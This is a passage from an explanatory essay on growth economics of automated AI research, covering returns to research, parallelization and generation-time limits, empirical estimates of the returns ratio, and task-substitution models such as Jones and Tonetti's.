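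The growth rate in Young's equation has no upper limit, though it rises extremely slowly. Trammell and Korinek use a simpler form, in which technology grows at the rate g = f(R), where f rises with research effort R but never exceeds a ceiling, perhaps because experiments have to be run in sequence. With a fixed human population, the growth rate would stay constant below the ceiling. Automating research raises it toward the ceiling, but the long-run growth rate is still constant.

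How much room is left below the ceiling depends on the shape of f. One simple curve is

g = ḡ R / (R + c)

where ḡ is the ceiling and c is the research effort that achieves half of it. If the 36-fold rise in research effort between 1930 and 2015 doubled the growth rate, from 1 to 2 percent, c must be 1/34 of research effort in 2015. The ceiling is then 2.06 percent, and no number of AI researchers could make technology grow faster than that. But a power law with λ = 0.19 fits the same two points, and it predicts growth of 7.6 percent with a thousand times the researchers. Two points can't tell these curves apart, and neither can a century of roughly constant growth.

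Forecasts that extrapolate a constant λ are therefore vulnerable to this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 and finds that a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort would make technology about 50 times more advanced, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Technology would have to advance by an average of 39 percent a year, so any ceiling below that rate rules the result out. The paper acknowledges in a note that AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to divide as the number of researchers grew. It describes this as somewhat closer to Young's model.

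A ceiling as low as 2 percent is hard to reconcile with Kremer's long-run data, which suggest that larger populations innovated faster for thousands of years. Those populations may have been too small to reach the ceiling, but then growth must have levelled off at about the time that research became a large profession, which would be an unlikely coincidence. A much higher ceiling is more plausible. Human research would never have come near it, so it would not appear in the historical record, but it could still limit AI research.

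### Machines that build machines

Even a low ceiling on research doesn't keep the economy from accelerating if machines also take over production. Trammell and Korinek's simplest case makes output proportional to AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how many machines each machine can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a constant share s of its output and machines don't wear out, the stock grows at rate sA. With A fixed, this is exponential growth. With A rising at a constant rate g, the growth rate itself rises exponentially:

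K(t) = K₀ exp[ (sA₀/g) (e^(gt) − 1) ]

This is the double-exponential path, and it doesn't require research to accelerate. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences, even if people saved less as they got richer, saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

The table compares this double-exponential path with a hyperbolic path, which ends in a singularity. On both, the stock of machines starts out growing by 20 percent a year, and that growth rate rises by 2 percent in the first year, to about 20.4 percent. The growth rate keeps rising by 2 percent a year on the double-exponential path, whereas on the hyperbolic path its yearly percentage rise increases in proportion to the growth rate itself.

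| Year | Growth, double-exponential (percent a year) | Growth, hyperbolic (percent a year) | Machines, double-exponential (start = 1) | Machines, hyperbolic (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 | 25 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 30 | 33 | 137 | 165 |
| 30 | 36 | 50 | 3,700 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 45 | 100 | 210,000 | 9.8 million |
| 50 | 54 | infinite | 29 million | infinite |

For the first twenty years, the two paths are so close that choosing between them would hardly change a forecast. Both are extraordinary by historical standards, mostly because they assume that the number of machines can grow by 20 percent a year from the start.

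Scarce land could stop the acceleration. If land earns 5 percent of income, growth here would settle at 40 percent a year. The double-exponential path in the table passes that rate after about 35 years.

### Would the ceiling be the same for AI?

Each additional human researcher is a separate brain that communicates with the others only through speech and text. AI developers can instead build larger systems whose parts exchange information quickly. Trammell and Korinek compare ignoring this difference to predicting the effect of population growth while assuming that everyone must live on a separate farm and nobody can gather in laboratories or cities. Larger AI systems might therefore have a higher λ than larger groups of people.

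Copies of an AI researcher also have less to explain to one another than human researchers do. They can start with the same training and working notes, without years of education, and then share code and experimental results. But they may also share blind spots. A thousand copies that all favour the same approach would contribute much less than a thousand people who disagree, at least until developers learn to make the copies differ in useful ways.

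AI researchers may also think faster, which could raise the ceiling even if parallel work adds nothing. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with fewer researchers and less time than today's companies, but the same total computing power. It argues that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect a company with many more, much faster researchers to make correspondingly more.

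The comparison is useful, but slowing researchers down can affect the pace of research much more than speeding them up by the same factor. In a research cycle with a week of thinking and a week of waiting for an experiment, making the thinking 50 times slower makes the cycle about 25 times as long. Making the thinking 50 times faster shortens the cycle to just over a week, so research is only about twice as fast.

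More hardware doesn't necessarily produce results sooner, because some computations can't start until earlier ones finish. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, give the example of language models that stopped improving on hard mathematics until they began to write out intermediate steps, which let them do more computation in sequence. A training run is also sequential. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening a run requires faster chips or better methods.

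Both of those are technologies, so the ceiling could rise as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek represent this as g = h(A) f(K), where h describes how the ceiling changes with the level of technology, A. They note that economists can only speculate about the shape of h, yet the forecast depends mostly on it. If research is always at the ceiling and h is proportional to A^0.1, each doubling of technology raises the ceiling by only 7 percent, but the model still reaches a singularity. That takes 500 years if growth starts at 2 percent a year, and 10 years for software that starts at 100 percent a year.

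### The technology of working in parallel

Trammell (2026) treats this moving ceiling as a separate input to research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI. The example is a robot factory whose engineers want to build robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and also includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

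Useful research effort is then whichever is scarcer: the research effort available, R, or the most that current tools can absorb, P. A simple version of the idea production function with this limit is

Ȧ/A = δ [min(R, P)]^λ A^(−β)

If P grows at least as fast as R, the limit doesn't change the usual results. If P grows more slowly than R but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, a singularity still occurs, but later. If P only just keeps up with that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't accelerate indefinitely. When the returns ratio r is below 1, the feedback loop is too weak to produce explosive growth, with or without the limit.

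Small differences in P can matter a great deal. Take the software loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 (r = 1.2), which starts at 100 percent growth a year and reaches a singularity after 10 years if nothing limits parallel work. Now let the limit bind from the beginning, and let P rise by a fixed percentage each time efficiency doubles:

| Rise in P per doubling of efficiency | Years to singularity |
|---|---|
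| 100 percent | 10 |
| 87 percent | 25 |
| 80 percent | 100 |
| Below 78 percent | never |

The margin is wider when r is higher. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values behind the tenfold speed-up in 17 months, P has to rise by only about 65 percent per doubling. Nobody has measured the real percentage, so it is hard to say which row of the table is most realistic.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks parallelization technology has usually kept pace with the number of researchers. AI could change that by increasing the number of researchers far more quickly. Because AI copies are easy to coordinate, P may jump sharply when they replace people, but a single jump only postpones the limit if R keeps growing faster than P afterwards.

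Trammell argues that a company couldn't try everything at once however many chips it had, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Someone therefore has to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment would show at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work, and repeating it with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size can grow. Fixing the time helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the task.

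### How long each turn of the loop takes

The time each cycle takes can also limit a feedback loop, even one that uses any number of researchers efficiently. Ord calls this time the loop's generation time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the sound builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. These steps are too short to notice, and an equation that treats the process as continuous describes it well. But when AI systems design their successors, each step can take months.

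The usual growth equations leave these steps out. They let every improvement start contributing to the next one immediately, and so allow infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If each round takes a fixed amount of time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the additions are.

Ord proves that when growth comes in rounds, a singularity requires exactly two things:

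- The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains must add up without limit, so that capability eventually passes every level.

Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so they meet the first condition. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the first condition because their total grows without limit.

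Ord compares two feedback loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity, because the rounds shorten too slowly. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability, yet this loop does reach a singularity.

If both loops start with a capability of 1, each finishes its fourth round after about 2.1 years. By then, the capability of the loop that never reaches a singularity is a 620-digit number. The other loop's capability is 3.1, and its singularity is still almost a century away. Over the next few years, the loop without a singularity is therefore far more worrying.

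Growth can thus be super-exponential without shrinking generation times, as long as each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If capability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year. Its doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but capability remains finite at every date, so a shrinking doubling time is evidence of acceleration but not of an approaching singularity.

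Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can already take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that organises its own work. But each covers a small part of AI research and would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. Designing better ways to train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

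Given a minimum generation time, the path Ord considers most plausible starts with progress at its human pace, which then accelerates as automation shortens each round. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided that each round still brings the same percentage gain. Growth eventually slows as capability approaches some upper limit.

A limit on the loop's speed can change a forecast within two years. In the software loop that reaches a singularity after 19 months, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Suppose each doubling is one turn of the loop and no turn can take less than a month. The loop reaches this limit after six doublings, or about 15 months. From then on, efficiency doubles every month, 4.5 times as fast as at the start, so the tenfold speed-up never happens. Efficiency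 still rises more than 16,000-fold in two years, compared with about 40-fold without any acceleration.

The one-month floor is only an assumption, and a round could bring more than one doubling. But the example suggests that the theorem is useful to a forecaster when considering how far generation times can fall from their present length, which may determine the maximum speed of progress. Whether they would eventually fall to zero has little bearing on the next few years. Ord also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress each year, which could be dangerous even without any acceleration.

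Forecasters also have to be careful about which quantity they expect to explode. The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is roughly the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. A time horizon could become infinite simply because a system had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. That system might still be unable to learn new skills on the job, and a later system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

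Generation times are easier to observe than the long-run behaviour of an equation. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report these times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

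## Measuring the returns to research, and what the data cannot separate

Whether automated research leads to a singularity or to a surge that fades depends largely on the returns ratio, r = λ/β. Nobody can observe this ratio directly, so economists infer it from how fast research effort and technology have grown in the past. In a semi-endogenous model, research effort that grows at a steady rate g_R eventually produces technology growth of g_A = r × g_R. Dividing one growth rate by the other therefore gives an estimate:

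r = g_A / g_R

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for the United States, using data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues collected for their 2020 study of research productivity. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year. Productivity, the part of output that workers, machines and schooling don't explain, grew by 1.41 percent a year. That makes r about 0.27, so each doubling of research effort came with a 21 percent improvement in technology. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and assumed λ = 1. They got β = 3.1, or r = 0.32, which is close to the one third that Trammell and Korinek use.

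The method assumes that growth is steady. Dividing the rates gives too low a ratio while technology growth is still speeding up in response to a larger workforce, and too high a ratio while it is slowing down. For example, if research effort starts doubling every ten months in an economy with a true ratio of one third, λ = 1 and 2 percent growth, then after three years research effort is growing by 83 percent a year and technology by only 13 percent, both continuously compounded. Dividing 13 by 83 gives 0.16, about half the true value. The method is therefore least reliable when AI begins to expand research effort quickly.

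### What to count as research and as progress

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing total US spending on intellectual property by a typical researcher's wage, for which they used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Graduates in 2015 were a very different group from graduates in 1949, because far more people went to college by then.

Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of three fifths corrects for a related problem, which is that the average ability of researchers falls as the profession grows. If productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year, the ratio implies that effective research effort grew by only about 2.4 percent a year, less than half the uncorrected rate. The correction more than doubles the simple estimate of 0.27, though it changes only the measure of research effort and leaves productivity growth the same.

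How broadly a field is defined can matter even more. Suppose the number of people working on one kind of software grows from 10 to 1,000 in ten years, while the wider field they learn from grows from 10,000 to 20,000. The narrow count's exponential growth rate is 6.6 times the wide one's, so using it gives a returns ratio 6.6 times lower for the same progress. Young fields are especially prone to this because they start with few people. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the decline and they could not assemble a matching series for research.

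Progress is hard to measure too. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth after 1978. The estimate based on official output figures is 3.6 percent a year, while the one based on a different output series is roughly zero. US data are less controversial, but economists still have to decide how much growth came from schooling, or from workers moving into better jobs, before attributing the rest to technology.

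Computer chips have the highest well-known ratio, about 5. That figure counts equipment as well as people, so the ratio for researchers alone is lower. Critics have also argued that the figure is particularly sensitive to how one measures research effort.

### Estimates for software

Software is a better guide to the software loop than the whole economy is, but its record is shorter. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that its contributors have updated frequently since 2013. They converted gains in its playing strength into savings in computing power, counting about 100 Elo rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They estimated r at about 1, which is the threshold for the software loop. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, but a count of chess programmers leaves out most of the research that made neural networks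 useful.

The main estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, also estimate that r is above 1 for AI software.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates are very uncertain. Their 90 percent intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is clearly above the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a more recent paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses growth rates from AI companies. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about 1.

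| Field | Returns ratio | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | Productivity and research spending divided by wages |
| US economy (Ekerdt and Wu) | 0.6 | Research effort corrected for falling average ability |
| Computer chips (Bloom and colleagues) | 5 | Chip efficiency and research spending |
| Chess software (Erdil and colleagues) | About 1 | Stockfish's playing strength |
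| Three areas of AI research (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | Efficiency gains and numbers of authors |
| AI companies (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 1 | Efficiency gains, staff and computing power |

The software estimates cluster around r = 1, the threshold between a software loop that fades and one that ends in a singularity. None of these methods is nearly precise enough to distinguish r = 0.9 from r = 1.1.

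The AI estimates may also measure the wrong kind of progress. They use training efficiency, but the number of AI systems that can do research depends more directly on the cost of running a trained model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two kinds of efficiency. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher.

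*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and argues that one ratio isn't enough because growth accelerates only if both exceed 1. Even with an estimated return of 1.4 for efficiency, growth might not accelerate if AI systems were slow to learn the research tasks they still can't do.

### Small exponents or large ones?

Even a perfect estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, would not determine either one. If r is one quarter, λ could be 1 and β 4, or λ could be 0.1 and β 0.4. In the first case, ten times as many researchers would make technology grow ten times as fast, at least briefly. In the second, they would make it grow only 26 percent faster, but the gain would fade much more slowly.

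Economists can separate the exponents only by using periods when research effort and technology moved differently, and the US data contain very few. Both series rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces 67 years of observations to the equivalent of about three.

In the idea production function, the values that make the observed history most likely are λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42. Their ratio is 0.245, close to the simple estimate. But the standard error on λ is 0.82, so values from 0.51 to 2.15 are within one standard error of the best fit. Across that range, ten times as many researchers could initially speed up progress by anything from about 3 times to about 140 times.

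The fit could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers has no effect. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if researchers had no effect, random variation would produce a relationship at least this strong about 13 percent of the time. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 simulated histories, 6 gave a negative λ. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity growth must have other reasons for believing it.

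Technology would hardly have advanced as it did if nobody had worked on it, but that shows only that having some researchers matters. A forecast depends on how much the next million would add. The test therefore does not rule out a λ close to 0, in which case β could also be close to 0. The estimate of β = 3.1 depends on assuming that λ = 1.

Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Sequeira and Neves that pooled many studies and found that returns diminish fairly strongly as more researchers work at once. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which average λ = 1.40, fit badly with this finding. The mismatch suggests that something besides the number of authors was speeding up AI research.

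A sudden change in research effort would be much more informative about λ and β than another decade of smooth growth. If a company doubled its research effort overnight, researchers could infer λ from the immediate jump in progress and β from how fast the gain then faded.

### Falling productivity within a field

Bloom and colleagues found that researchers in many separate fields have become less productive. This fits a β above 0, but it also fits the second-generation model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, in which new products keep replacing those that have run out of possible improvements.

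In such an economy, an economist would measure a high β for film cameras alone but might measure a β of 0 for the whole economy. We cannot use evidence from within a field to determine which model describes our economy, because the models differ in what they predict when people leave one field for the next.

Economists could instead test the two families on the growth of whole economies. Semi-endogenous models predict that if research effort grows more slowly, technology growth eventually slows in proportion. In second-generation models, technology growth depends on research effort per product, so it need not slow much if the number of products also grows more slowly. Jones's comparison of research effort with growth was a similar test, and it was strong evidence against first-generation models, whose predictions were far from the data. The predictions of the two remaining families are much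 closer together.

Suppose r = 1/3 and technology has been growing by 2 percent a year when growth in research effort drops from 6 to 3 percent a year. The table shows technology growth in the following decades, in percent a year.

| Years after the slowdown | Semi-endogenous, λ = 1 | Semi-endogenous, λ = 0.25 | Second-generation, constant research per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
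| 10 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If λ is low, the models' predicted growth rates differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point after twenty years. Growth varies so much from year to year that Jones's comparison could not rule out a change several times as large. Wars, recessions and changes in schooling also affect growth, so economists can easily interpret such a weak test as support for whichever model they started with.

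The second-generation prediction also requires a count of products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues treat each business establishment as one product, which is convenient but counts a restaurant the same as a chip factory. A different count would give a different history of research per product.

They think the debate has remained unsettled since the mid-1990s because adjustment is slow. When a policy or a larger market raises the level of technology, the effect can look like a permanent rise in the growth rate for decades. Economists have therefore mostly judged the models by how well they fit other facts, such as the sizes of firms and how often they close. Those facts are worth explaining, but they provide little evidence about what happens when research effort grows a hundredfold.

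### Researchers or computing power?

AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed to progress. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so an estimate that leaves chips out can make researchers look far more productive than they are.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on people and computing power, with λ = 0.75 and β = 1, and that computing power grows three times as fast as the number of researchers. Each 1 percent increase in researchers then comes with a 3 percent increase in computing power and a 2 percent increase in research effort, which speeds up progress by 1.5 percent. Someone who counted only researchers would conclude that λ and r are both 1.5 and predict a singularity. With computing power fixed, the true value of r is 0.375, and the software loop fades.

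This might explain why Ho and Whitfill's average λ is as high as 1.40. Chan and colleagues agree that growing computing power probably biases estimates of r upwards. Counting authors also creates errors, which could go in either direction.

Besides the cost of experiments, another problem is that some improvements work well only on large models. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves much computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

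They use two formulas to show what this could mean. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, T the computing power that a company uses for training, and C the capability of the resulting model. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

As long as T is larger than A, the two formulas give the same capability, so even perfectly accurate data from such a period can't distinguish them. But if the company stops adding computing power, better algorithms keep raising capability indefinitely under the first formula, while under the second, capability stops at T². At that point the company lacks the computing power to benefit from further improvements in its algorithms.

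Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Companies may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more computing power every year. If their supply were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. We can't tell from past progress how many such algorithms there are to find.

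### A direct estimate of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strongly better AI systems speed up the development of the next ones. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the returns ratio, r;
- the percentage rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability, written as a decimal;
- the number of units of capability gained from each 1 percent improvement in efficiency, multiplied by 100.

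Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, each e-fold increase in efficiency (a factor of about 2.72) adds 4.5/ln 2, or about 6.5 points. With r = 1, research effort must therefore rise by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for every additional point.

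Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The observed figure appears to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than tenfold over the same period.

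Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort if experiments still need the same chips. In a separate survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

The average may still understate the most recent gains. If the benefit of one more point rose steadily from zero and averaged 9 percent over the period, the last point was worth about 17 percent, slightly above the 15 percent threshold. If productivity only doubled, the last point was worth about 9 percent by the same calculation. The gap between the average and the threshold is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak for most of 2025, but weaker evidence about late 2026.

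The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. The next table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite all of these estimates, though the highest covers every stage of development and the others cover only initial training.

| Annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns ratio | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
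|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42 percent |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7 percent |

A 9 percent gain per point would already be enough under the highest estimate, but under the lowest, AI would have to become several times more useful to researchers.

Another way to estimate the middle number, the effect of capability on research effort, also suggests that the loop has been weak. Cunningham and colleagues express the value of one ECI point as an equivalent percentage increase in the number of AI researchers, then multiply it by the share of research spending that goes to running those AI researchers. Older data suggest that one point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. To reach the 15 percent threshold, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets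 on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30 percent, and their entire research budgets if it is worth 15 percent. They probably spend far less, but the 15 to 30 percent range is based on data from 2023, before AI agents could do much research.

More recent figures suggest rapid change. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a person. Li and colleagues caution that such figures measure how much the company uses agents and cannot be converted into an estimate of r.

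More agent time does not always produce much more progress. In July 2026, METR reported how far AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more money on the task. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 percent speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost no more. This was a single run on one task, but it shows how a little AI use can produce a large gain even when further use adds little.

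### What AI companies could measure

Much of this uncertainty exists because economists lack data that AI companies already have or could collect. The growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain because companies have published little about the computing power used to train models since 2024. If companies disclosed these figures and tested their algorithms at several scales, economists could estimate how much progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips.

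Growth in research effort is harder to estimate from outside a company. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by how much the company spends on each. If the company divides its budget sensibly, these spending shares indicate how much each input contributes. Staff numbers are partly public, but there are almost no data on spending to run AI researchers.

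That gap could soon matter a great deal. Suppose AI researchers take up 5 percent of research spending and their number grows 100-fold in six months, while the other inputs keep tripling every year. Research effort would then grow about 37 percent faster than the other inputs. If efficiency still tripled every year, the simple method would give a returns ratio of 0.73 instead of 1. Part of this drop might be temporary, because a surge in research takes time to improve technology.

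Companies could also find out how much researchers depend on computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. The easiest alternative they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

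An experiment would be more convincing. A company could give similar teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how fast each improved the same system. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company can change the number of AI researchers on a team within minutes. Comparing teams with the same computing power but different numbers of AI researchers would show the returns to parallel research, and tracking their progress as the easy improvements ran out would show how quickly ideas get harder to find.

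## Incomplete automation and scarce compute

The families of growth models differ in how technology responds to research effort, R. They don't specify how R changes when AI systems take over some research tasks while people still do the rest, or when the number of AI researchers grows faster than the supply of chips for their experiments. If research needs all of its inputs, a shortage of one caps R, which can rule out a singularity in models that would otherwise predict one.

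### How easily one task replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, σ is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of the two towards the cheaper one. At σ = 0 they don't shift at all, because they need the inputs in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. The standard formula for combining two equally important inputs, x and y, is

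R = [½ x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose AI research consists of two tasks, writing code and deciding what to try next. AI takes over the coding, while people still make the decisions at their old pace. The table shows how research effort changes from its starting value of 1.

| σ | Ten times the coding | A thousand times the coding | Unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
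| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |

Even infinite coding produces only a finite amount of research if σ is below 1, but there is no limit if σ is 1 or more. These cases would be hard to tell apart early on, since a tenfold increase in coding gives fairly similar results for σ = 0.7 and σ = 1 (first column).

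Suppose that research involves many equally important tasks, that σ = 0.5, and that AI supplies unlimited labour on 90 percent of them. If people put the same effort as before into the remaining tasks, research effort rises tenfold. If the people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, and research effort rises 100-fold. With σ = 0.3, the two increases are only 2.7-fold and 27-fold.

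These ceilings don't depend on β, because they limit research effort itself. In a first-generation model with β = 0, λ = 1 and initial growth of 2 percent, the 100-fold increase raises growth to 200 percent a year. Growth then stays at that rate, which prevents the singularity that feedback would otherwise produce. In a semi-endogenous model with β = 3, the same increase eventually makes technology 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate if the number of human researchers keeps rising as before.

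With a fixed set of human tasks and σ below 1, neither model produces a singularity, but they differ on whether growth stays high. However, if β is below 0, growth can explode without any increase in research effort.

### Weak links across the economy

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it in November 2026. A March draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change, sets σ at 0.3 and describes tasks as "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

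Their simplest example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of US output. Making every software task infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise it by less than 20 percent. These calculations leave the other tasks unchanged, so they exclude any new technology that the added software or cognitive work might help invent.

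The full model includes that effect, and Jones and Tonetti calibrate it to the history of automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines began doing each one. On this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

In the model, a company automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch therefore saves almost nothing at first, but the machine then improves faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this advantage has been at least 3 percentage points a year. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they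 already did.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

To forecast growth, they add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, the semi-endogenous values used for the whole economy in earlier examples. Research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too. Better ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks and produce more ideas.

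In the first scenario, automation continues as it has in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. A singularity follows shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

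Long-run growth depends on those last tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. Yet in the first scenario, growth data would look the same on both paths for about 75 years.

In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth then explodes if the combined strength of the feedback exceeds 1, much as the software loop explodes when r exceeds 1. The strength is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95, just below the threshold, in the first scenario. By the draft's approximation, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the strength in the first scenario to about 1.1, so growth would eventually explode, though not soon.

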